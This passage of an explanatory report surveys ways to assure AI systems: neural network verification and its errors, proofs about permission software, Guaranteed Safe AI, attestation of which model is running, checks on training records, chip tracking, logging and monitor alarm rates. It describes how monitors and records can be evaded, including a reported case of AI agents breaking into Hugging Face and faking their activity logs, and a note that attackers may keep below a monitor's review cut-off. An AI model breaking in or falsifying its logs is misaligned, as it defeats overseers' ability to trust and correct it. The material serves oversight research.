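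A proof of robustness doesn't mean that a label is correct, either. The two vision transformers label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include image classifiers that their creator considers state of the art for this kind of training. One of them labels about 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only about 35% of the images get a label that is both correct and provably stable when every pixel value can shift by up to 3% of its range. CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, and ordinary classifiers label well over 90% of its images correctly.

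### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers have bugs, like other software. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but most tools that report a proof give no evidence that another program could check. Competition organisers can usually detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample.

To test whether verifiers wrongly report proofs, the α,β-CROWN team built false properties with well-hidden counterexamples. In 2025 there were 50 of them. The verifiers NeuralSAT and CORA reported proofs for 12 and 18 of them, respectively.

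Whether these counted as errors depended on how the scoring treated rounding. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but chips round their results, so a counterexample found on one machine may narrowly fail on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice. CORA had two errors and NeuralSAT five when a counterexample had to hold exactly on the organisers' machine. Allowing a discrepancy of one millionth raised these figures to 20 and 17, and the increases of 18 and 12 match the numbers of false proofs. A third tool, NNV, went from no errors to 19. The winner had no errors under either scoring method.

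In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded errors by neural network verifiers: one for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for a newcomer, Agate, whose developer blamed a last-minute bug. These counts include both false proofs and failures to supply a valid counterexample.

The competition organisers cannot always tell which tool is right. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have a better method, or its results may be wrong. The problem set's creators warn that it may fail to expose a faulty verifier because, before the competition, they removed most properties that a standard attack could refute. ACT's ten errors on other sets are a reason for caution.

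One way to reduce the rounding problem is to verify the program that runs the network, using the machine's own arithmetic, instead of an idealised formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 pieces of C code for testing tools that do this. The code ranges from single units to whole networks, and the correct verdict for each piece is known in advance. The competition's organisers also hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

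### How far the proofs reach into language models

Language models are transformers, which multiply their internal quantities together and compare them using exponentials. These operations do not divide neatly into an active and an inactive case, which makes them harder to bound. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents tighter bounds that prove many properties earlier methods could not, and the advantage grows with the number of layers. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also presents a method intended to give more precise proofs. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers.

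Memory also limits verification, because standard implementations have to fit the weights and the data for the bounds on one chip. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) splits both across several chips, using techniques that developers already use to train large models.

The competition's sentence classifiers show how researchers often work around these limits. A language model turns each sentence into a short list of numbers, and the verifier examines only a tiny network that sorts these lists into two classes. In one case, the network detects whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. Researchers wrote paraphrases of a question, converted them to numbers and drew a box around the results. A proof then covers every point in the box. But nobody has proved anything about the language model that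 produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box.

Other researchers prove smaller claims about real transformers. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, extracts the part of a transformer that carries out one task and turns statements about that part into claims that a program can check on a finite set of inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks for correspondences between kinds of transformer and simpler, well-understood abstract machines. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to prove limits on probabilities instead of a guarantee for every case.

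Nobody appears to have proved a safety property of a frontier model for all prompts, and faster tools alone would not make such a proof possible. To prove that a model gives a novice no meaningful help with a biological weapon, someone would first have to define which answers are harmless. A second model could judge the answers, but the proof would then show only that this model classifies every answer as harmless.

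An employer can state a useful property much more easily. For any two applications *x* and *x*′ that differ only in the applicant's age, the provider might promise that

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| ≤ 2,

so that age never changes the score by more than two points. This compares two runs of the same network, which the competition's standard language for properties could not express until a new version came out in 2026. If the screener were a small network working on figures such as years of experience, current tools could probably settle the matter. The screener on the model card, however, is a fine-tuned language model. Even a successful proof would cover only the age field, leaving the network free to mark down an early graduation date.

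### Permission checks and other ordinary software

Much of people's control over an AI system depends on ordinary software around the model, such as the code that decides which files an agent may open or whether an action needs approval. Programmers write this code line by line, and it is usually small enough to verify.

Suppose the employer gives an AI agent the job of sending rejection letters, but only after a recruiter has approved each one. The specification could require that, in every possible run of the software, each letter is preceded by an approval with the same application number. The verifier can treat the model as a source of arbitrary text and prove that this property holds whatever the model outputs. The proof applies even if the model can recognise a test or has a hidden objective, as long as every letter has to go through the verified code.

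The classic example of a program verified this way is seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. In 2009, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues finished a proof that its 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. Designing and writing the program took about two person-years, and the proof took about 20. The researchers had to assume that the hardware and the compiler, which translates C into machine code, worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler.

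Verified software has since withstood serious attacks. In a programme run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, engineers installed seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. Professional hackers who started with control of one part of its computer system could not reach the flight controls. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), from the British research funder ARIA, cites that programme as evidence that formally verified software can be secure in practice, and suggests that AI could make formal verification faster and cheaper.

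### AI-written proofs

Formal proofs made sense for very little software when they cost ten times as much as the program itself, but AI is changing that. In 2025, researchers gave off-the-shelf language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for code and a proof that it met them. The specifications came from a collection of 12,504, written for three systems in which a computer can check such proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, where an automatic solver fills in much of the proof, on 44% in Verus, which checks programs in the Rust language, and on 27% in Lean, which requires a much more explicit proof. On an older type of Dafny task that involves only the proof, the best success rate rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

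People do not have to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a small, well-tested program called a proof checker checks every step. Failed attempts pose no risk, since the checker rejects them. ARIA adds that a proof checker is harder for a model to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all the cases.

AI can also write the verifier, but this alone doesn't provide the same protection. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to create vibecheck in two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error, more than tools that specialist groups had been developing for years. Users still have to trust vibecheck's own code, as they do with most of its rivals.

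### Specifications that are wrong or trivially true

The models in the 2025 experiment started with a formal specification, so the results show that AI reduces the work needed for proofs, but not whether it can decide what to prove. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme on mathematical guarantees, makes the same point about proofs on a very large scale. As AI does more of the proving, people's trust increasingly depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them.

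A program can meet its specification and still be useless. Software that never sends a letter satisfies the requirement that an approval come before every letter, so the employer also has to require that each approved letter goes out. A CV screener that gives everyone 50 points satisfies the requirement that age never change a score. A proof about every input in *X* is worthless if a mistake in defining *X* leaves it empty.

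Other specifications guarantee less than they appear to. A proof that the agent sends only letters with a recorded approval still holds if the agent can write to the list of approvals and approve its own letters. Removing that permission would not help much if a recruiter approves 200 letters in a minute without reading them, because the specification can require a recorded approval but not careful thought. Some legal duties have no formal statement.

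Engineers can easily catch some of these mistakes. They can use the verifier to search for one example that satisfies all the assumptions. If none exists, *X* is empty. They can also delete the approval check from the program and rerun the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require that check. Ammann wants AI to help by showing people unusual cases and hidden assumptions, but someone who knows the hiring process still has to recognise which cases are wrong.

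### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the most ambitious proposal for using proofs. It proposes that powerful AI systems come with quantitative guarantees about their effects on the world, which requires three components.

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
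- A verifier produces a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification if the world model is right, and other people can check this proof.

For an AI that balances an electricity grid, the world model would cover power stations, lines, demand and the chance that equipment fails. The specification might limit the probability of a blackout in any year to one in 10,000. A gatekeeper, a program between the AI and the grid, would let through only control plans with a valid proof.

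Each component has attracted objections, starting with the world model, because a proof about a model doesn't cover what the model leaves out. Well-known equations describe how a power line behaves, but none describe what a chatbot's millions of users will do with its advice, or most of what happens in a living cell. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues reply that the model needs to be accurate only where safety depends on it, and that it can allow for a range of possible behaviours where nobody knows the right one. Ammann's plan adds a monitor that compares the model with events as they happen and raises an alarm when they diverge. These answers work well for a power grid but much less well for a general-purpose chatbot, because a model that allowed for everything the chatbot's users might do would rule out almost any answer.

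One objection to the specification is that "harm" has no agreed definition, and a capable AI could do damage while fully complying with a definition that has a gap in it. The reply is to avoid defining harm in general and to give a system with a narrow job a narrow specification, such as voltage limits. Ammann suggests comparing the probability of a bad outcome with its probability if the AI did nothing. People still have to decide how much risk to accept, and Ammann's plan treats this as a problem for the social sciences, including how to combine the views of those affected. The reply is convincing for narrow systems, but it offers no guarantees for general-purpose systems, where many of the worst risks lie.

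The proposal does not require anyone to verify the large AI, and this is its best answer to the objection that little can be proved about a large network. The AI can design a small controller and supply a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. One kind is a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that falls at every step until the system settles. If a checker confirms that the quantity always falls, the system is stable, however the AI found the function. The leading tools solve all 80 of the competition's drone problems, which are of this type, but those networks have 275 parameters and six inputs, while a national grid has thousands of components.

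Also, the gatekeeper protects people only from AI systems whose owners choose to put them behind it. Developers who sell general-purpose models have had little reason to accept such a restriction.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK has funded the main attempt to put these ideas into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has a budget of £59 million. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the proposal's lead author, and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to build the mathematical tools, train specialised AI to use them, and demonstrate the results on physical systems such as energy grids. Success was supposed to help persuade governments and companies that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

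Much of that plan has changed. In November 2025, ARIA dropped the specialised AI because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon. It moved the £18 million set aside for that AI to the tools. ARIA later cancelled the second phase of the work on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. It said the programme had relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not become openly available, and that this had turned out to be wrong. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and that the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

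The results so far are mostly preparatory. The project ARIA highlights is about medicine supply. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses for AI, which it is now developing with companies. Teams are also working on the open-source tools. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A call for proposals that closed in July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them.

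Verifying software such as a firewall is a much more modest goal than proving that an AI system is safe, but it is more achievable. A verified firewall protects a water system from an attacker's AI as well as from a human attacker, and the system's operator needs no agreement with the AI's developer.

If such software comes into use, a company may give a regulator a proof about a system the regulator has not seen. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems. The regulator needs good reason to believe the proof applies to the system actually in use, and the company may want to provide that reason without revealing its code.

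## Cryptographic and hardware checks on how a model was trained and run

Suppose auditors examine a frontier developer's model on Monday and find that its safeguards work. On Wednesday, the developer may fine-tune the model or replace it with a cheaper one, and the audit's findings would then no longer apply. A customer who sends the developer a question over the internet on Friday sees only the text of the answer, and can't tell from it whether the audited model wrote it.

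Testing a model's answers doesn't prove which model a provider is running. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to catch providers that secretly swap models. A provider can save money through quantisation, which means storing each of the model's weights with less precision. Programs that can tell different models apart by their writing style about 98% of the time did no better than guessing at telling a model from its quantised version. Asking a model what it is reveals little more than a family name and a developer, and the provider can change that answer with a hidden instruction. A provider can also use the real model for any question that looks like a test, and the substitute for the rest.

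### A fingerprint of the weights

The tool that takes the least computation is a cryptographic commitment. The auditor runs the file of model weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, that is typically 256 bits long. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. The developer publishes the hash, ideally in a tamper-evident log. The developer then can't pass off another file as the audited one, and the hash doesn't reveal the weights. Bluemke and colleagues suggest a public registry of models, audits and findings, where a customer could look up the hash.

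A frontier model's weights are too large to hash in full every time a server reads part of them. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models on protected hardware, uses a hash tree instead. Its software cuts the weights file into blocks, hashes each block, and then hashes the hashes in pairs until one is left, called the root. A terabyte of weights in 4-kilobyte blocks makes about 268 million blocks, but checking one block against the root takes only 28 other hashes, so the server can check each block as it reads it.

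A published hash doesn't show which file the developer's server has loaded. It also won't change if the developer alters something that wasn't hashed. If only the weights were hashed, for example, the developer could remove a filter or rewrite the model's standing instructions and the hash would still match. Developers can hash the filter and instructions too, but then every small edit produces a new hash, and someone has to decide which edits call for a new audit.

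An auditor who holds a copy of the weights can link the hash to real answers by posing as a customer and repeating the computation. Two honest runs often differ because of random word choice and rounding. *DiFR* (2025) has the provider and the checker use the same random numbers, which leaves little room for innocent variation. The method detected a model quantised to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or pieces of text. If a provider used a substitute for 5% of requests, 60 random checks would catch it about 95% of the time. But a provider that cheated only one customer would probably escape detection, and few developers will hand over a copy of their weights.

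### Attestation by protected hardware

Attestation lets customers check their own answers without having the weights. It relies on a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for almost exactly the Monday and Friday problem. On Monday, the model and the tests go into an enclave, which runs the tests and signs a statement containing the hashes of the model and the tests, along with the result. The statement goes into a public log. Friday's check then works as follows, with the usual protection against replaying old statements added.

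1. The developer starts its serving software in an enclave. The processor hashes the software as it loads, and this hash is the measurement.
2. The software fetches Monday's statement, loads the weights and hashes them. If the hash differs from Monday's, the software stops.
3. The customer sends a fresh random number. The processor signs that number together with the measurement and an encryption key that exists only inside this enclave. It signs with a secret key that ties the statement to the manufacturer.
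4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published one.
5. The customer encrypts the question with the enclave's key. The answer comes back with a signed receipt that contains the hashes of the model, the question and the answer.

If the developer fine-tuned the model on Wednesday, the software stops at step 2. If the developer runs the altered model outside an enclave, it cannot produce the signature.

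Many developers deliberately serve a quantised version of the model they audited, and this version would also fail at step 2. Schnabl and colleagues have an enclave quantise the model and sign a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. This shows where the smaller model came from, but not that it behaves the same way. In their experiments, a 4-bit version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test and a 16-bit version scored 58.9%, though part of that gap came from other differences in the set-up.

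The customer has to trust the manufacturer to have built the chip properly and kept the signing keys secret, and also has to trust the software that the chip measured. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) says that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". A program could load the audited weights, hash them, and then send every question to another model, and its measurement would still be genuine. To rule this out, someone has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the result has the published measurement. *They don't care about this* (2026) notes that most users lack the skill to do this, so in practice they rely on others. Developers may also not want to publish their serving software. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to attest that secret software has a stated property, which would help a regulator who receives a proof about code it has never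 seen.

Researchers have broken protected hardware by physically attacking it, and Intel (2025) says its enclaves are not designed to withstand such attacks. Supporters of attestation mostly accept this weakness and propose further layers of protection. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers so that each party can choose which to trust, though a flaw in any of that hardware could then expose the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, mentions enclosures that prevent or record tampering. Such measures are probably enough against a company tempted to save money at a customer's expense, but a government with physical control of the chips is much harder to stop.

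Speed used to be a serious objection too. Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran on ordinary processors and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Recent AI chips have their own protected mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that this mode slowed models by only 1–3% on Nvidia's B200, although standard software settings increased the slowdown to 30–40%.

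The largest models run on many chips at once, and *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) explains that a customer cannot yet verify the software and routing tables that connect them. The report on the May workshop judged current protected modes generally unsuitable for large-scale use of models whose weights take up several terabytes. Anthropic has nonetheless built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. In *AIR v1* (2026), a draft standard for receipts, each receipt covers one request to one model. An AI agent that makes 300 requests to finish a task would leave 300 receipts, and the draft leaves for later how to chain them together.

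### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip manufacturer. It lets the developer prove that an answer came from a committed model, without revealing anything else about the weights.

This is possible because checking a computation can take far less work than doing it. A language model spends most of its effort multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the developer claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*. The customer picks a random column of numbers *r* and compares

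*A*(*Br*) with *Cr*.

The two are always equal if *C* is correct, and almost certainly differ if *C* is wrong anywhere. When all the arithmetic is done modulo a large prime *p*, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/*p*. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes about 69 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 50 million. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer answers similar random challenges about numbers that a commitment keeps hidden.

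Producing a proof takes much longer than checking it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, an established system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a framework that can handle the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, and its proofs stay the same size however large the model is. However, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) called such proofs infeasible for large models.

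noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* compares earlier results with much faster ones that the start-up Attestable published in August. On a single H100 chip, Attestable's system proved the computation of Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, at 53 tokens a second. A text of 16,000 tokens, the longest the system can handle, takes about five minutes to prove and less than a second to check. A 2025 preprint had reported 150 seconds per token for a model a quarter of the size, or more than 41 hours for a thousand tokens. Much of the difference comes from hardware, because the older system ran on one core of an ordinary processor.

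The customer on Friday would still have two reasons for caution. Attestable's system rounds the numbers in its matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers, so if Monday's auditors tested the model at full precision, the proof covers a slightly different model. The company has also not said which proof system it uses, so outsiders cannot tell how hard a proof would be to forge, and customers again have to trust a supplier.

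*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* offers a compromise that needs less computation. The developer commits to every intermediate number in a computation, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds, the check takes about 12, and the proof is 3.4 megabytes. A single check can miss cheating elsewhere in the network, so the method is better for deterring cheating by a provider that answers millions of questions than for proving that any one answer was computed correctly.

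### When the right model gives a bad answer

A successful check shows the customer that the audited weights produced the answer, but not that the answer is acceptable. If the auditors missed a hidden objective, the check confirms that the model with that objective is in use. Similarly, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes how a developer can prove that a published safety filter ran when its agent produced a response. The developer could produce the same proof for a weak filter.

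There is a good case for building cryptographic and hardware checks. Participants at the May workshop valued them because they would show whether the model in use is the one outsiders evaluated or a modified version to which the results no longer apply. Developers have their own reason to want them, since the same checks would reveal tampering by an employee or intruder.

### Evidence about training

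A developer might claim that it left certain biology papers out of a model's training data, or that it trained the model with less computing power than a legal threshold. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that enforcement of such thresholds depends on self-reporting, because nobody has a working technical check on training.

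In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed a check called proof-of-learning. During training, the developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and records the data used between them. A verifier then repeats some segments of the training, starting each from its earlier checkpoint, and sees whether the result is close to the later one. It can't require an exact match because rounding can make the results differ slightly. To save effort, the verifier mainly checks the segments where the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues expected that forging such a record would take at least as much work as honest training.

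Forging a proof-of-learning turned out to take less computation than training the model. In 2022, Zhang, Liu and colleagues started from a finished model and invented a series of checkpoints leading up to it. They then slightly altered the training examples so that each segment the verifier repeated fell within its tolerance. A year later, a group that included several of the inventors of proof-of-learning found simpler methods. A forger can take steps so small that the tolerance hides them, or fake most of the training and include a few large, genuine steps for the verifier to find.

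Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud responded in 2023 with a stricter record, the training transcript. The developer has to commit to its data and settings in advance, and a random seed it cannot choose afterwards determines the starting weights and data order. This makes it much harder to invent a history for a finished model. They also used the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the data supposedly used just before it, the model probably never trained on that data. These checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning published by then.

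Small additions are still hard to catch. Suppose a transcript has 10,000 segments and the verifier repeats 300 of them, chosen at random, using about 3% of the original training compute. If the developer falsified 1% of the segments, the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the developer falsified only one segment, the chance is 3%, and one segment may be enough to teach a model some hidden behaviour.

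The verifier also needs the data and the checkpoints, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs could avoid revealing them, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long it would take to prove the training of models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The estimates add up timings of individual operations and have not been tested by proving a complete training run. Frontier developers train much larger models for months.

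### Looking for undeclared training

Even a perfect transcript describes only one training run. In 2023, Shavit proposed a way to look for undisclosed runs. Each AI chip would occasionally record a hash of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read their records and ask the owner for a transcript that accounts for each record. As with the segments of a transcript, checking 300 randomly chosen chips would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding a secret run that used 1% of the owner's chips, provided the recording worked and the chips used in that run had records of it.

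The chips in today's data centres do not keep such records, and rival governments would be unlikely to trust records from each other's chips. Several proposals therefore involve monitoring the data centre from outside the chips.

- **Network taps.** Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would put a tap on every data cable that leaves the building and hash everything that passes. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. A separate device would scrub out hidden messages, such as those in the timing of signals. They expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months.
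- **Power sensors.** The current that a chip draws varies with its work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200, including cases in which someone hid training inside a declared job of answering users. Sensor data is coarse, which makes it easier to fool but also less likely to leak the weights.
- **Memory challenges.** Mauricio Baker of the RAND Corporation told the May workshop about using proofs that a chip has erased its memory. If a chip can show that random data fills its spare memory, it has no room there for an undeclared model.

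*AuditBench*-style tests would not reveal a model that a developer is hiding, because the developer would never submit it for testing. The highest assurance levels for company audits would therefore depend on cryptographic and hardware checks.

Researchers have mostly designed these checks for a future agreement between countries that distrust each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) combines six layers of checks. Some are on the chips, some are elsewhere in the data centre, and some rely on people, including whistleblowers. The layers are meant to fail in different ways, so if a country fooled the sensors, an engineer might still report it. No such agreement exists, and according to the May workshop, many of the methods were not ready for large-scale use.

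### Counting and locating chips

All of these checks depend on knowing which chips to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses how to confirm that "known compute" is not being used for a large training run, but such a check misses any data centre that nobody has reported. Shavit proposed tracking chips from the factory onwards so that nobody could secretly collect enough to train a frontier model. Advanced AI chips are easier to track than most goods because few factories can make them, but this approach does not account for chips bought before tracking began, and smugglers already move chips across borders.

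A server can estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a message. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore sends a challenge and gets a signed reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is no more than about 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, could not reply in under 38 milliseconds. A chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying the signing key out of the chip. According to TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, the former engineer Tim Fist expects the method to locate chips at the country level.

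The United States may soon require something of this kind. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that House members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. In March 2026, an industry association that includes Nvidia called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes a different account from Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill. He said Nvidia's own representatives reacted in private with "yeah, of course we can do this." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already work on H100 chips.

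Congress has since taken up chip tracking in its annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text released on December 8 would require businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it within days. The bill would also require licences for remote access to AI chips. The licences matter because a location check doesn't show who is using a chip, and a company in China can rent one in Malaysia over the internet.

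The law may not lead to signal-based location checks, because the version that a House committee passed in March let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that periodic inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could move or borrow chips before the inspectors arrive.

Reuel and colleagues' warning about surveillance also applies to chip tracking. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill does not call for GPS tracking or "kill switches". CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that a draft excluded consumer hardware and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. This is a fair answer if tracking only uses a chip's reply time to estimate which country it is in. But the draft only postponed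 more intrusive measures, such as slowing chips down or collecting data on their use, until after a feasibility study. Once chips have a secure channel for reporting their location, using it to report other information would be a much smaller step.

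## Logs, monitoring and incident reports

A hardware check can show which model is running, but someone still has to watch what the model does. After release, software logs events, compares measurements with a baseline, and flags suspicious cases for people to review. The company reports the most serious cases to an authority.

### What goes into a log

A log is a list of events that software records automatically, in the order they happen. The table shows two invented entries, one for the CV screener and one for the AI agent that sends the employer's rejection letters.

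| Field | CV screener | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and time | 48,211; 12 November 2026, 09:14:07 | 90,377; 13 November 2026, 16:02:51 |
| Version | Screener 4.2; hash of the weights | Agent 1.8; hashes of the weights and standing instructions |
| Input | Application 7731, stored elsewhere; hash of the CV | Task: send the approved letters for job 204 |
| Result | Score 64; not recommended (threshold 70) | Sent a rejection letter to applicant 7731 |
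| Human involvement | No recruiter opened the CV | Recruiter 12 approved this letter and 39 others within three minutes |
| Hash of previous entry | a90f… | b25a… |

If applicant 7731 complains, the employer can find out from the log which version scored the CV and that nobody read it. The CV is stored outside the log, so the employer can delete it later without altering the log.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer in daily operation. The Article doesn't specify which events to record, except for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data.

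A draft standard, prEN 18229-1, fills in some of this. It is the logging part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* that CEN, a European standards body, sent to its members for comment in May 2026, and it may still change. Under the draft, logs must let an authority reconstruct enough of a system's operation to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Logged events can include something that should have happened but didn't, such as a recruiter's review. Providers must keep reconsidering which events to log. Where harm would be irreversible, they must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The Act's minimum is six months, but a rejected applicant may take longer to discover a pattern of discrimination.

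### How chained hashes reveal changes

A company under investigation may be tempted to edit its logs. To make edits visible, the logging software includes the hash of each entry in the next one:

*h*ₙ = H(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁),

where H is the hash function. Say entry 48,211 has the hash 7c1e, which entry 48,212 therefore contains. If someone later raises the score from 64 to 71, the hash of entry 48,211 becomes something else, perhaps d04b, and no longer matches.

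Whoever controls the whole log can hide an edit by recomputing every later hash, so an outsider needs to hold a recent hash. The employer could send the latest one to a regulator every night, which would expose any later change to entries logged up to then without revealing anything about the applicants.

A hash chain cannot show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it, or whether an event was never logged. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, they faked parts of their activity logs, according to a METR report described by the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A hash chain would have preserved the fake entries, so the program that writes the log has to run where the agent cannot reach it.

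### Detecting drift

Drift is a change in a system's inputs or behaviour since its last assessment. The CV screener's model card reports that 14% of applicants aged 50 or over reach the top fifth. Suppose the provider pools its customers' logs for November and finds that only 50 of 500 such applicants did, or 10%. If the true rate were still 14%, the standard error of a monthly figure would be

√(0.14 × 0.86/500) ≈ 0.0155.

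The drop is about 2.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a deviation that large in about one month out of 100.

The fall would trigger an alarm set at two standard errors but not one set at three. However, a provider that tracks 20 measures at the lower threshold should expect about one false alarm a month. An employer with only 50 older applicants could see the same fall and have little reason to suspect a problem, because the standard error would be almost five percentage points. Employers therefore depend on the provider to notice many of these changes.

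Monitoring can detect a change in a hiring system's results for older applicants without showing the cause. For example, those applicants may have started applying for different jobs. A system that treated them badly from the start will show no drift. Employers also rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so a decline in the system's accuracy may never appear in the data.

For systems built on language models, Paul and Nandy watch for changes in the past 24 hours of outputs, in the documents the system consults, in its standing prompts and in any add-on weights. They also test for new abilities every month. Lesser changes trigger an automatic retest within four hours. More serious changes also trigger a human review within 48 hours, and a new ability triggers a full reassessment.

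### The arithmetic of rare events

Drift detection looks for changes in averages, but a single action can also do serious harm. Take a company whose agents carry out a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. Its monitor, usually another AI model, catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

real alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

That makes about 10,100 alarms, fewer than one in 100 of them real. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes about 840 hours, a full working day for 105 people, and the monitor still misses five harmful actions. For half the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01% without missing any more harmful actions.

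Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may also start dismissing real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar problem in training. Automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer.

The table compares some ways to reduce the work, assuming that reviewers judge every case correctly. The second monitor keeps 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones.

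| Approach | Cases reviewed a day | Hours | Harmful actions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alarm | 10,094 | 841 | 95 |
| Add a second monitor | 585 | 49 | About 85 |
| Review the 1,200 highest-ranked alarms | 1,200 | 100 | 11 if the ranking is useless, 95 if it is perfect |
| Review 1,200 alarms at random | 1,200 | 100 | About 11 |
| Review 1,200 actions at random | 1,200 | 100 | Usually none |

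The second monitor saves the most time but misses about ten more harmful actions, and it will miss many more if both monitors make the same mistakes. With ranking, nobody reviews alarms below the cut-off, so an attacker who learns what scores highly can stay below it.

Random samples of all actions are suited to finding common faults, such as recruiters approving too hastily. Paul and Nandy set the sample size based on the smallest deviation they want to detect and how confident they want to be. They also check whether items are entering the queue faster than reviewers can clear them.

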